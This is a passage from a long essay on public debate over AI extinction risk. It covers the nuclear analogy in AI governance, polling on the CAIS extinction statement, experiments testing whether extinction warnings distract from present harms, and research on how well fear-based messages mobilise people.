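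Sunak was now describing the size of the risk in his own words. He hedged the claim twice, but not all the coverage kept both hedges. Kinnard (2023) kept the warning and the caveat together in an Associated Press report, *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. Brooksl titled a video of the remarks "AI may pose risks equal to nuclear war", which keeps "may" but changes a rough comparison to equality. BGR's headline, *AI Could Pose A Risk On The Same Scale As Nuclear War*, is cautious, but the article reports him as saying that the risk "is on the same scale".

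Sunak bears some of the responsibility, because a prime minister who mentions nuclear war can expect it to make headlines. Others at the summit were less careful. Kinnard reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, compared AI with the Nazi threat that Bletchley's codebreakers had fought, and said AI "could be just as dangerous".

In a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, a former defence secretary recalls having access to information on how much destruction a nuclear war would cause. The writer now considers superintelligent AI a threat "analogous in scale" and wants governments to prohibit it. The comparison applies to a future technology, not to the chatbots people use today.

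### What has happened before

COVID-19 killed millions of people, and two atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Scientists know how a virus spreads and what a warhead does to a city. Extinction from AI has no precedent, and researchers who fear it do not agree on how it would happen.

Afina and Lewis base much of their argument on this difference. They write that nuclear weapons posed a "known, quantifiable existential risk" from early in their development, whereas in June 2023 there was "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential and catastrophic risk from AI. Four months later, the British Government Office for Science wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier systems. Both statements can be true, and the disagreement is about who has to produce the evidence. Huw Price tried to settle that question with his comparison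 of emergency rooms and criminal courts.

Defenders can also point to nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, several of which concern the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945. Scientists then knew that a bomb was possible in theory, but nobody had died from one. The physicist Leó Szilárd urged his colleagues to keep their fission research secret and tried to alert policymakers, with limited or ambiguous success by one account that Hatz cites. If AI is at a similar stage, the absence of victims is weak evidence against the danger.

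The physicists of 1939, however, could describe the chain reaction that would make a bomb explode. Historians also remember Szilárd because the bomb worked. A scientist who warned of an impossible weapon would be less well remembered, so one successful warning is a poor guide to how often such warnings come true.

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is much stronger for catastrophic risks than for loss of control. If terrorists used AI to design a contagious pathogen, the result would be a pandemic, and doctors would understand how it killed, but it would be uncertain how much AI had helped.

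Another objection is that nuclear war gives people the wrong picture of how AI would do harm. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, summarises an article that instead compares AI to nuclear winter, the slow and uncertain collapse of climate and harvests after a nuclear exchange. On this view, AI disrupts global systems gradually, through disinformation and polarisation, and all-or-nothing thinking risks repeating mistakes that drove the nuclear arms race. The comparison changes how a disaster is expected to unfold more than how large it would be, since a nuclear winter could kill more people than the explosions. But the summary doesn't explain how disinformation could lead to harm on the scale of a famine.

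### Scarce materials, private firms and harmless uses

Viruses, fallout and software all cross borders, so governments have good reason to discuss them together. They are less alike in what a government could do to stop them.

Afina and Lewis point out that a country cannot build a nuclear bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and that inspectors can detect minute traces of these materials. Horowitz and Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that AI has no equivalent "excludable" input, one that its owners can keep from others. Advanced chips come closest, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their production and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have taken many advanced Nvidia chips into China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms could reduce the number of chips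 a developer needs.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, also reject the nuclear model but are more hopeful about controlling chips. They call it a "fortunate" similarity that both technologies need finite physical inputs, and estimate that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. Controls on chips could therefore limit who trains the most advanced models. They could do little about a model that a developer had already released, because anyone can copy it and cheaply remove its safeguards. In this respect AI is more like a virus than a warhead, since every copy can produce more copies. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) similarly argues that AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences rather than its physics, and that the main difference is how fast AI spreads.

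Governments built the first atomic bombs, but private firms build most AI. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. They add that nuclear engineers can run a power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so inspectors have a fairly clear line to watch. AI has no such line, because a model that helps chemists find new drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

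Horowitz and Kahn argue that having even one old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while AI's military value grows gradually as its performance improves. They allow that superintelligence could be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting advantage, but call it "an ambiguous and unproven concept".

That exception matters because the former defence secretary and many others who warn of extinction have superintelligence in mind. The critics mostly compare nuclear weapons with the AI already used in offices, banks and armies, while the defenders compare them with a system nobody has built. Such a system might differ less from nuclear weapons in some ways. If only a few companies with enormous data centres could train it, governments could monitor it more easily than ordinary software, at least until someone copied it.

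### What policy the analogy suggests

People who want AI controlled like nuclear technology usually start with the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957. It promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects civil plants to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Sam Altman and Guterres have proposed a counterpart for AI, and Horowitz and Kahn report that Demis Hassabis has cited the agency as an example.

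The academic proposals are more varied. Under the "Chips for Peace" plan that Hatz describes, participating countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict chip supplies to countries that stayed out. "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" adapts the logic of nuclear deterrence. Each great power would refrain from pursuing superintelligence alone because it would know that rivals could sabotage its data centres. For military AI, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) defends nuclear arms control as the main model, arguing that the risks are comparable in size and that AI researchers already share some intuitions about deterrence. It concedes that no historical analogy captures AI perfectly.

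Hatz argues that nuclear history can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it includes failures as well as models to copy. In 1946 the United States presented the United Nations with the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of nuclear raw materials and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. China might see an AI plan that kept American companies ahead in much the same way. Soviet spies also infiltrated the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the bomb. One scholar in the review concludes that laboratories should not put off safety research until just before they build very powerful AI, because leaks of their secrets would leave them little time for it.

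The 43 works are not a fair sample of opinion on the analogy, because Hatz chose studies that look to the nuclear field for lessons. Even so, most of those that discuss an atomic energy agency for AI stress its limits. Critics elsewhere prefer other models altogether:

- Afina and Lewis suggest a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged releases and audits, and an international scientific body inspired by the climate panel.
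- Klyman and Piliero want governments to restrain behaviour where they cannot contain a technology. Their examples include the American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which requires warning of dangerous manoeuvres. They also want companies to assess risks before release, as laboratories do for research on lethal pathogens.
- Horowitz and Kahn would build on existing standards bodies, such as those for aviation and telecommunications.

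None of these critics wants AI companies left unregulated. A drug regulator can keep a product off the market until its maker has tested it, which is stricter than anything Sunak announced. Critics can also oppose governing AI like nuclear weapons and still accept that the risks are comparable in scale. Klyman and Piliero list catastrophic risk among the things that nuclear weapons and AI share. Sunak himself compared AI with nuclear war in scale, then chose an expert panel modeled on the one for climate change, much as Afina and Lewis had recommended.

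### How people respond to the sentence

Pollsters asked Americans about the extinction statement within days of its release. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 2,407 adults on 2 and 3 June 2023 and weighted the results to match the population. It estimated that 59 percent agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. That July, YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* (2023) reports that 70 percent agreed. One poll sampled adults and the other sampled voters, so the gap does not show that opinion shifted in six weeks.

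Students were less persuaded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the statement. Rethink Priorities had also found that disagreement was highest among people aged 18 to 24, although it still estimated that a majority of them agreed. Both surveys are two or three years old and predate much of the recent progress in AI. In March 2026 Kestin and Soares put the same wording to people attending a talk on extinction from AI. Of the 89 who completed surveys before and after the talk, 93 percent already agreed before it began, but they had chosen to attend, so the result is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

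For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities recruited another 1,101 Americans and analysed the comments of the 342 who rejected the statement. The most common reason, which 36 percent gave, was that other problems mattered more, especially climate change, while 23.4 percent denied that AI would cause extinction and 21.6 percent said it was not a threat yet. Some comments gave more than one reason. One person complained that Siri could not take dictation reliably. Another said they had written a paper in 1984 on how AI would destroy humanity, and that everyone was still here 39 years later. Fewer than 3 percent dismissed the fear as science fiction.

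Many dissenters thought the statement compared the scale of the risks, as the headline writers did, when it was about their priority. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad", and others called it unfair or extreme to put AI on the same level as pandemics. Rethink Priorities points out that such people might still support action on AI, and that the comparison may have put them off. The people who agreed may have read the statement in just as many ways, so the 59 percent figure does not measure how many Americans think AI is as dangerous as nuclear war. The reasons people gave also came from a fairly young, unweighted sample, and people do not always know why they hold an opinion.

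### Why agreement costs nothing

Because the sentence says "a" global priority, a respondent can agree about AI, pandemics and nuclear war, then add climate change and hunger, without ranking any of them lower. Agreeing also doesn't require her to accept a tax, a longer wait for a useful product or less money for a hospital. Some people also tend to agree with any serious-sounding statement that an interviewer reads out. Rethink Priorities itself warned that agreement might not carry over to specific policies. In the same June poll, it estimated that 68 percent of adults worried about AI only a little or not at all in daily life.

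In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans to choose the one threat most likely to cause human extinction. Nuclear war was chosen by 42 percent, a pandemic by 8 percent and AI by only 4 percent. The question was about probability, so someone could choose nuclear war and still consistently call AI a priority. But the different results when people must choose show that we can infer little from the 59 percent figure about how they rank the three dangers.

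Newer polls show a similar gap between believing in the risk and treating it as a priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) discusses a survey of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026. Of these voters, 27 percent thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction was likely did not name AI.

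AI ranks higher among people's concerns when they are asked to think further ahead. In a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years (GZERO Media, 2026). That put it ahead of immigration and energy security. The survey asked about AI development in general, so respondents' concerns could include lost jobs and deepfakes as well as extinction.

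## Whether extinction warnings reduce public concern about present harms

Polls taken after years of warnings can't show how the warnings changed people's beliefs. Researchers can test whether talk of extinction makes people care less about fraud, bias or lost jobs only by showing it to some people and not to others, then comparing their answers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments of this kind, with 10,800 participants in all. These experiments led Arvind Narayanan to give up the distraction argument.

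### Five headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about present harms such as biased decisions, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the quality of the writing would not differ between groups.

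Study 1 took place on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 on 21 May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 on 13 June with 4,800 Americans. All participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The samples were balanced by gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

Participants in Study 1 rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this question mixed up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3 they used all three questions.

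The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 points in Study 3. Even so, participants in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely.

If the distraction hypothesis is correct, people who read the extinction headlines should have rated present harms lower. The table shows how their ratings changed.

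| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
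| Impact if they occur | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

P is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually take values below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data. If none of them were true, three or four would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance (69 × 0.05 = 3.45). The adjusted P corrects for the number of tests.

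Six of the seven estimates are increases, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. The same people answered several of the questions, so the estimates are not independent tests. After adjustment, only the increase in Study 1 is clearly more than chance, and it comes from the question that Hoes and Gilardi later found ambiguous.

### The one sign of distraction

The exception is the impact rating in Study 2. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. The average would fall by the same amount if 42 of every 100 readers lowered their rating by one point and the rest kept theirs the same. The adjusted P value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence is nearly as strong as it would be at 0.049, which would count as a finding, so narrowly missing the threshold is not a good reason to dismiss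 the result.

The fall in ratings may be a contrast effect. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity may give biased hiring software a lower rating without caring about it any less. The same headlines also seemed to make people think present harms were more likely, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of interest in them, although that increase may have been due to chance.

Study 3 did not reproduce the fall. Its estimate was an increase of 0.11 points, with a P of 0.45. These two figures are enough to work out roughly how large a fall the study could have missed:

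1. A P of 0.45 means that the estimate lies about 0.755 standard errors from zero. A standard error is the typical amount by which luck moves an estimate of this kind.
2. One standard error is therefore about 0.11 ÷ 0.755, or 0.146 points.
3. The usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, here about 0.29 points.
4. The interval therefore runs from about −0.18 to +0.40.

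Hoes and Gilardi do not report this interval. It is calculated from their rounded figures, so either end could be off by about 0.02 points. A fall of 0.42 points is well outside the interval, but a fall of 0.18 is just about compatible with it. That smaller fall is equivalent to 18 in 100 readers each lowering their rating by one point. Study 3 is therefore good evidence against a large drop in concern, but it cannot rule out a small one.

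The same method gives an interval for Study 2 of −0.71 to −0.13 at its widest, which barely overlaps with the one for Study 3. If the true effect were the same in both studies, luck would produce a gap this large only about one time in a hundred. That figure makes the gap seem more surprising than it is, because the Study 2 result is the largest fall among many results, and the most extreme result usually owes something to luck. The studies also differed in ways that could matter. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated only one randomly chosen statement about present harms, whereas those in Study 3 rated all of them. The simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.16 points.

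The title of Hoes and Gilardi's paper says that talk of existential risk does not distract from AI's present harms. In the results section, they say only that they found no "consistent evidence" that it does. This weaker claim fits their figures better.

### What the ratings leave out

Participants in Study 3 gave existential risks about the same impact rating as present harms. This is strange, since the present harms included misinformation, which is much less severe than the end of humanity. American voters in the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought existential risks would do much more damage. Perhaps many of Hoes and Gilardi's participants gave a high rating to anything that sounded bad. If so, the impact question was poorly suited to detecting a change in priorities.

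Ratings also let people report high concern about every risk at once. Someone can rate extinction, deepfakes and unemployment nine out of ten, even though she has only one vote and limited time to read the news. Hoes and Gilardi asked for rankings in the first two studies, but their main test uses ratings.

Reading five headlines once is also very different from hearing about extinction for months from a prime minister, scientists and the evening news. By February 2024 the extinction statement was eight months old, and many people in the control group must already have heard the warning, so the experiments measured only what five more headlines added. They took place two years before the Hugging Face breach and Jacob Coxon's resignation, and people who have followed those stories might react differently. ChatGPT's rewriting made the headlines easier to compare but less like the news, because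 readers normally know which newspaper they are reading and often trust some newspapers more than others. Participants answered straight away, so the experiments could not detect effects that take weeks to develop or show whether any immediate effect lasted until the next morning.

Hoes seems to have had such limits in mind when she described the result. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as if it were human, similarly takes the experiments as evidence against distraction among individuals, but not in agendas, funding or regulation. The campaigners outside Bletchley were complaining mainly about agendas, and a survey of the public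 cannot settle whether they were right.

### The finite pool of worry

In the 1990s the psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that concern about the environment falls when other worries become more prominent. *Credible Threat*, which compares how people see coronavirus and climate change, also calls it a "worry budget". If the pool is finite and AI extinction takes up part of it, people have less worry left for other problems, including deepfakes.

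Early tests mostly supported the idea. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025), a review of the evidence, reports that concern about climate change seemed to fall in Britain and the United States during the recession that began in 2008. Argentine farmers who became more worried about the climate became less worried about politics. After the 2011 earthquake and nuclear accident, people in Japan worried more about some dangers and less about others.

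The pandemic was a much harder test, because it gave an unusually large number of people something new to worry about. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, questioned the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Of four measures of how serious people thought climate change was, three did not change significantly, and the fourth, seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Asked in the middle of the pandemic which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent chose COVID-19. Whitmarsh had earlier found evidence for the idea that new worries displace old ones, in a study showing that the recession displaced concern about the climate in Britain.

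School strikes, Extinction Rebellion protests and the Australian wildfires also fell between the two surveys, and might have raised concern about the climate while the virus lowered it. Evensen and colleagues could not rule this out, but they think it unlikely because people who had heard about these events did not change their views more than others did. They suggest instead that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of people's worries. Present harms from AI have not been in the news nearly as long, and concern about them may be easier to reduce.

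The team also counted words in about 124 million British tweets. The share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 percent between March 2019 and February 2020 to 0.064 percent between March and August 2020. People were talking about climate change much less but thought it just as serious. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe a study of several countries by Sisco and colleagues, which found that attention to climate change fell during the pandemic while worry often held steady or rose. Sisco's team concluded that people might have a finite pool of attention rather than of worry.

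This distinction matters for the dispute over AI because Hoes and Gilardi measured something close to worry, while critics complain mostly about lost attention. If AI follows the same pattern, talk of extinction could take up newspaper space and ministers' time without making anyone think deepfakes are less serious. Both sides would then be partly right. The critics would still have to show that lost attention does damage even when concern stays the same, which is plausible because officials often respond to what people are currently talking about.

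Other tests have had mixed results. A Norwegian study found a small fall in concern about the climate during the pandemic, but a study of several European countries found an increase. Błaszczyk and Dyczek also cite survey experiments by Genschel and colleagues, in which messages that mentioned COVID-19 or Russian aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policies, compared with messages about climate alone. This is some of the better evidence for a trade-off because it is experimental and concerns policy. However, another experiment found that the war in Ukraine did not make Germans less willing to support climate action.

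Błaszczyk and Dyczek used a telephone survey of 2,014 adults in Ukraine in the autumn of 2023, more than a year and a half into the full-scale invasion. Just over half said the war had changed their lives completely, yet 49 percent were rather or very worried that they would personally suffer from extreme weather linked to climate change within three years. The figures do not show how worried they would have been in peacetime, but they do show that people living through a war can still worry about a slower danger. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, also calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed, and warns that worry is not the same as anxiety.

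### Whether worries about AI rise together

In most of these studies, the competing worries were largely unrelated. A virus, for example, gives people no reason to think the climate is in danger. The risk of extinction and the harm from deepfakes, however, both come from AI. Someone who becomes convinced that AI companies cannot control their products may also trust them less with her medical records.

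In *Study Report*, published by the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M. describes an October 2025 survey in which 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 issues, from misinformation and job losses to superintelligence and the suffering of AI systems. Every pair of concerns was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that two concerns rise and fall exactly together. People who worried more about superintelligence tended to worry more about misinformation too.

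The positive correlations between worries about AI count against the idea that people fall into two camps, one afraid of future harms and the other of present ones, but they do not show that one worry causes another. Some people are anxious about everything, and some give high ratings on any scale. Either tendency would produce positive correlations even if extinction warnings reduced concern about bias. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong forum post that quotes the abstract of Hoes and Gilardi's paper, claims in its title that the worries reinforce each other. The experiments do not quite support that. If the worries reinforced each other, the extinction headlines should have raised concern about present harms every time, but they clearly did so only in Study 1.

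Alarm about AI can spread to other subjects. In May 2024, American researchers gave 877 people a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's dangers, including surveillance, serious errors and unfeeling robots. Compared with people who had read only a definition of AI, they were 0.80 points more pessimistic, on a seven-point scale, about its effects on jobs, health care and other parts of life. Their support for developing AI further was 0.67 points lower. They were also slightly less confident that science in general solves more problems than it creates. The article was not specifically about extinction, so this is only indirect evidence. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but could not apply this rule to the comparison group, which had no article. The groups may therefore have differed in patience.

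### How far warnings change beliefs about extinction

A warning that doesn't change people's beliefs about extinction is unlikely to reduce their other concerns. Several experiments have tested whether extinction warnings persuade people, and most found small effects.

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) showed some Americans a single sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Of these, 55 percent supported developing AI, compared with 58 percent of people who saw no such message. A single sentence is a weak warning, and few people had used a chatbot in 2021.

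In 2024, AI Impacts, the group that ran the surveys of AI researchers, conducted four small polls with about 570 Americans, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, read one full argument, and then estimated it again. In the first poll, which included counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. In the main poll, which did not, 20 percent raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them and 65 percent did not change them.

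Katja Grace, who ran the polls with Nathan Young, calls them "small and scrappy", and the results for a control suggest that much of the movement in participants' estimates was noise. The control was a fake argument, which was only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments. It did poorly at raising their estimates, but its results were otherwise mostly similar to those for the real arguments.

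The argument from expert opinion raised estimates the least. This is a problem for people who quote the extinction statement, because its persuasiveness depends largely on who signed it. One reader of the results suggested that the experts' figure may have reassured many participants. The argument gave 5 percent as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, but participants' initial estimates had an average of 24 percent and a median of 11 percent.

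The polls also suggest that a warning's effect depends on whether people hear the other side. Hoes and Gilardi's participants read five headlines that all pointed the same way, as did AI Impacts' participants in the later rounds. When people heard both sides, the warning backfired. An experiment that included Rishi Sunak's caveats might therefore find an even weaker effect than one that used only the headlines.

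People who already know the field seem hard to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field randomly assigned AI experts one of four texts: an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older essay on the dangers of technology by Bill Joy, a vivid forecast of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. The experts rated nine statements before and after reading, including one about whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks. Their answers shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift could have been due to chance. Only 87 of the 111 experts continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the study could have detected only a large effect.

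The biggest change came after a Harvard talk where Greg Kestin and Nate Soares tested agreement with the extinction statement. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then answered questions from Kestin, a physicist, and the audience. Before and after the event, which took about an hour, they also asked those present how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose before and after answers they could match, the median rose from 50 to 70 percent.

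The median overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent and 60 to 80 percent, and the median is the range the middle person picked, so a few people crossing the 60 percent line could raise it by 20 points. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer.

Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them. Perhaps the newcomers were hearing the arguments for the first time, but they may also have been more inclined to give the answer the speaker wanted. No control group heard a different talk, and Soares, whose case the audience had just heard, was one of the two people who wrote up the results. The survey had no questions about bias,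 fraud or jobs, so it can't show whether the audience came to care less about them.

Present harms may even help people believe in the more distant danger. The consultancy Engagious tested messages about AI with American conservatives and others in the summer of 2026. Its report, *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), says the researchers had not foreseen the need for "a real world example of actual harm" to make catastrophic risks plausible. Adding the story of the Hugging Face breach made a real difference, though it also reminded people of *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Engagious was not testing the distraction hypothesis, but its experience suggests that people who want the public to take extinction seriously have a reason to keep talking about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) and *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describe two larger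 tests of which AI risks mobilise people. Extinction came last in both, which may be another reason to keep talking about present harms.

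## Whether frightening messages move the public and lawmakers to act

Rishi Sunak warned of extinction because he wanted governments to prepare for it. Psychologists use the term "fear appeal" for a message that describes a threat in order to change behaviour. They have studied for decades whether fear appeals get people to act, mostly in campaigns against smoking, dangerous driving and disease.

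### What makes a frightening message work

*A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (2000), by Kim Witte and Mike Allen, tested the theory that people judge a warning in two steps. They first consider how bad the threat is and whether it could affect them, and they ignore it if it seems trivial or remote. If it frightens them, they consider whether anything would help and whether they could do it. For example, someone who hears that a cheap test catches a cancer early can book the test. People who see no way out can still get rid of the fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated. Witte and Allen pooled earlier experiments and found, as the theory predicts, that frightening messages with a convincing remedy changed behaviour most, while those without one provoked the most defensive reactions.

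Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues did a broader analysis in *Appealing to Fear* (2015), combining results from 248 samples and more than 27,000 people. On average, a frightening message moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, which puts the typical person who saw one ahead of about 61 percent of the comparison group. Messages that included a remedy worked better, as did those that asked for a single action instead of a lasting habit. Unlike Witte and Allen, the team found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

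The extinction statement proposes no remedy. Sunak's speech offered little more, since he told listeners they did not need to lose sleep and the government would handle the matter. A reader who takes the threat seriously can write to a politician or sign a petition, but this helps only if many others do the same and a government responds. In most of the health experiments, by contrast, people benefit directly from their own actions. The reviews may therefore overstate how well fear can move people to act on AI.

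Climate change is a closer comparison, because nobody can solve it alone either. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues tested 11 messages on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. Gloomy news about the climate increased people's willingness to share information on social media the most, by about 12 percent. But none of the messages increased the effort people put into a tedious task that paid for planting real trees, and several reduced it.

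### Eighteen messages about AI

The Seismic Foundation, which researches public opinion on AI, ran one of the two tests in which extinction came last. Its partners were the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Their paper, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, does not list a funder. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, testing three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

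They used best-worst scaling. Each screen showed four of the 18 messages, and respondents picked the one most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative, and the one least likely to. Each person did this 15 times and saw each message three or four times, alongside different messages. A message gets a positive score if people pick it as most likely more often than as least likely, and zero if they pick it equally often as each. The method stops respondents from rating everything highly, a tendency that may have weakened Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on present harms.

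Jobs scored highest, followed by children, whose three messages also had the most consistent scores. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, which the team attributed partly to global tensions at the time. Existential risk scored lowest. According to the paper's abstract, it came last in every demographic group, but in the results section it was worst or second worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

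A ranking of this kind always puts some message last, even if it works almost as well as the others. Suppose messages about jobs would persuade 30 percent of people to sign a petition, and messages about extinction would persuade 28 percent. If everyone could sense the difference, the extinction messages would lose every comparison. The scores show that Americans preferred the other messages, but not that the extinction messages failed to move anyone, because every group received a message.

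Three messages per theme is also a small sample. Mental health did badly largely because of one line, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average rose to zero. Better-written messages might also have raised the score for extinction, though the team found that a message's theme mattered more than its wording.

Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, which people do poorly. The team's focus groups gave one reason to doubt the winning theme, as participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

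An average can also mislead because a movement needs committed activists more than mild approval from everyone. In a footnote, the team concedes that people who already work on AI safety "were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". The message that works worst on the public as a whole could therefore still be the best for recruiting activists. It has not recruited many so far. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026, and its organisers called that a major step forward.

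### Why *The Day After* worked

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* gives three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction work poorly. People avoid reminders of their own death, a tendency studied in terror management theory. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of AI improving itself ever faster feel unrealistic. They also engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred these reasons from work on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence for AI.

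The first reason, that reminders of death make people turn away, fits badly with the research on health campaigns. Many warnings about smoking mention death, and Tannenbaum and colleagues still found that such appeals work on average. It also fits badly with one of the paper's own examples. *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film, showed many people dying in a nuclear war and its aftermath, yet the paper counts it among the films that made the public take an issue more seriously.

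The team answers that nuclear war was not remote from experience in 1983. Schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions of people still remembered the firebombing of cities in the Second World War. That could also help explain why weapons of mass destruction did better than extinction in the 2025 test, since people can picture a bomb or an epidemic. But most of the bombed cities were in Europe and Asia, and the film's first audience was American. Few younger viewers in Kansas, where the film is set, had lived through an air raid. Seeing a familiar town destroyed may have mattered more than memory. Viewers also had a remedy to ask for, because the two governments with most of the weapons were already negotiating over them.

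If familiarity matters, communicators might be able to create some. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes an attempt to make distant policy risks feel close by having people write about them with an AI's help. In its first experiment, 333 Americans spent about six minutes writing a personal story in which cuts to medical training left them waiting 14 months for a specialist. Another 331 read a story about a girl cured of cancer, and 343 used the same tool to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The subject was science funding, though, and most people have waited for a doctor, while nobody has a comparable memory to draw on when imagining the loss of human control over AI.

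### Anger and the environment

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran the other test in March 2026. It registered its plans in advance, had 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. According to second-hand accounts of the results, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

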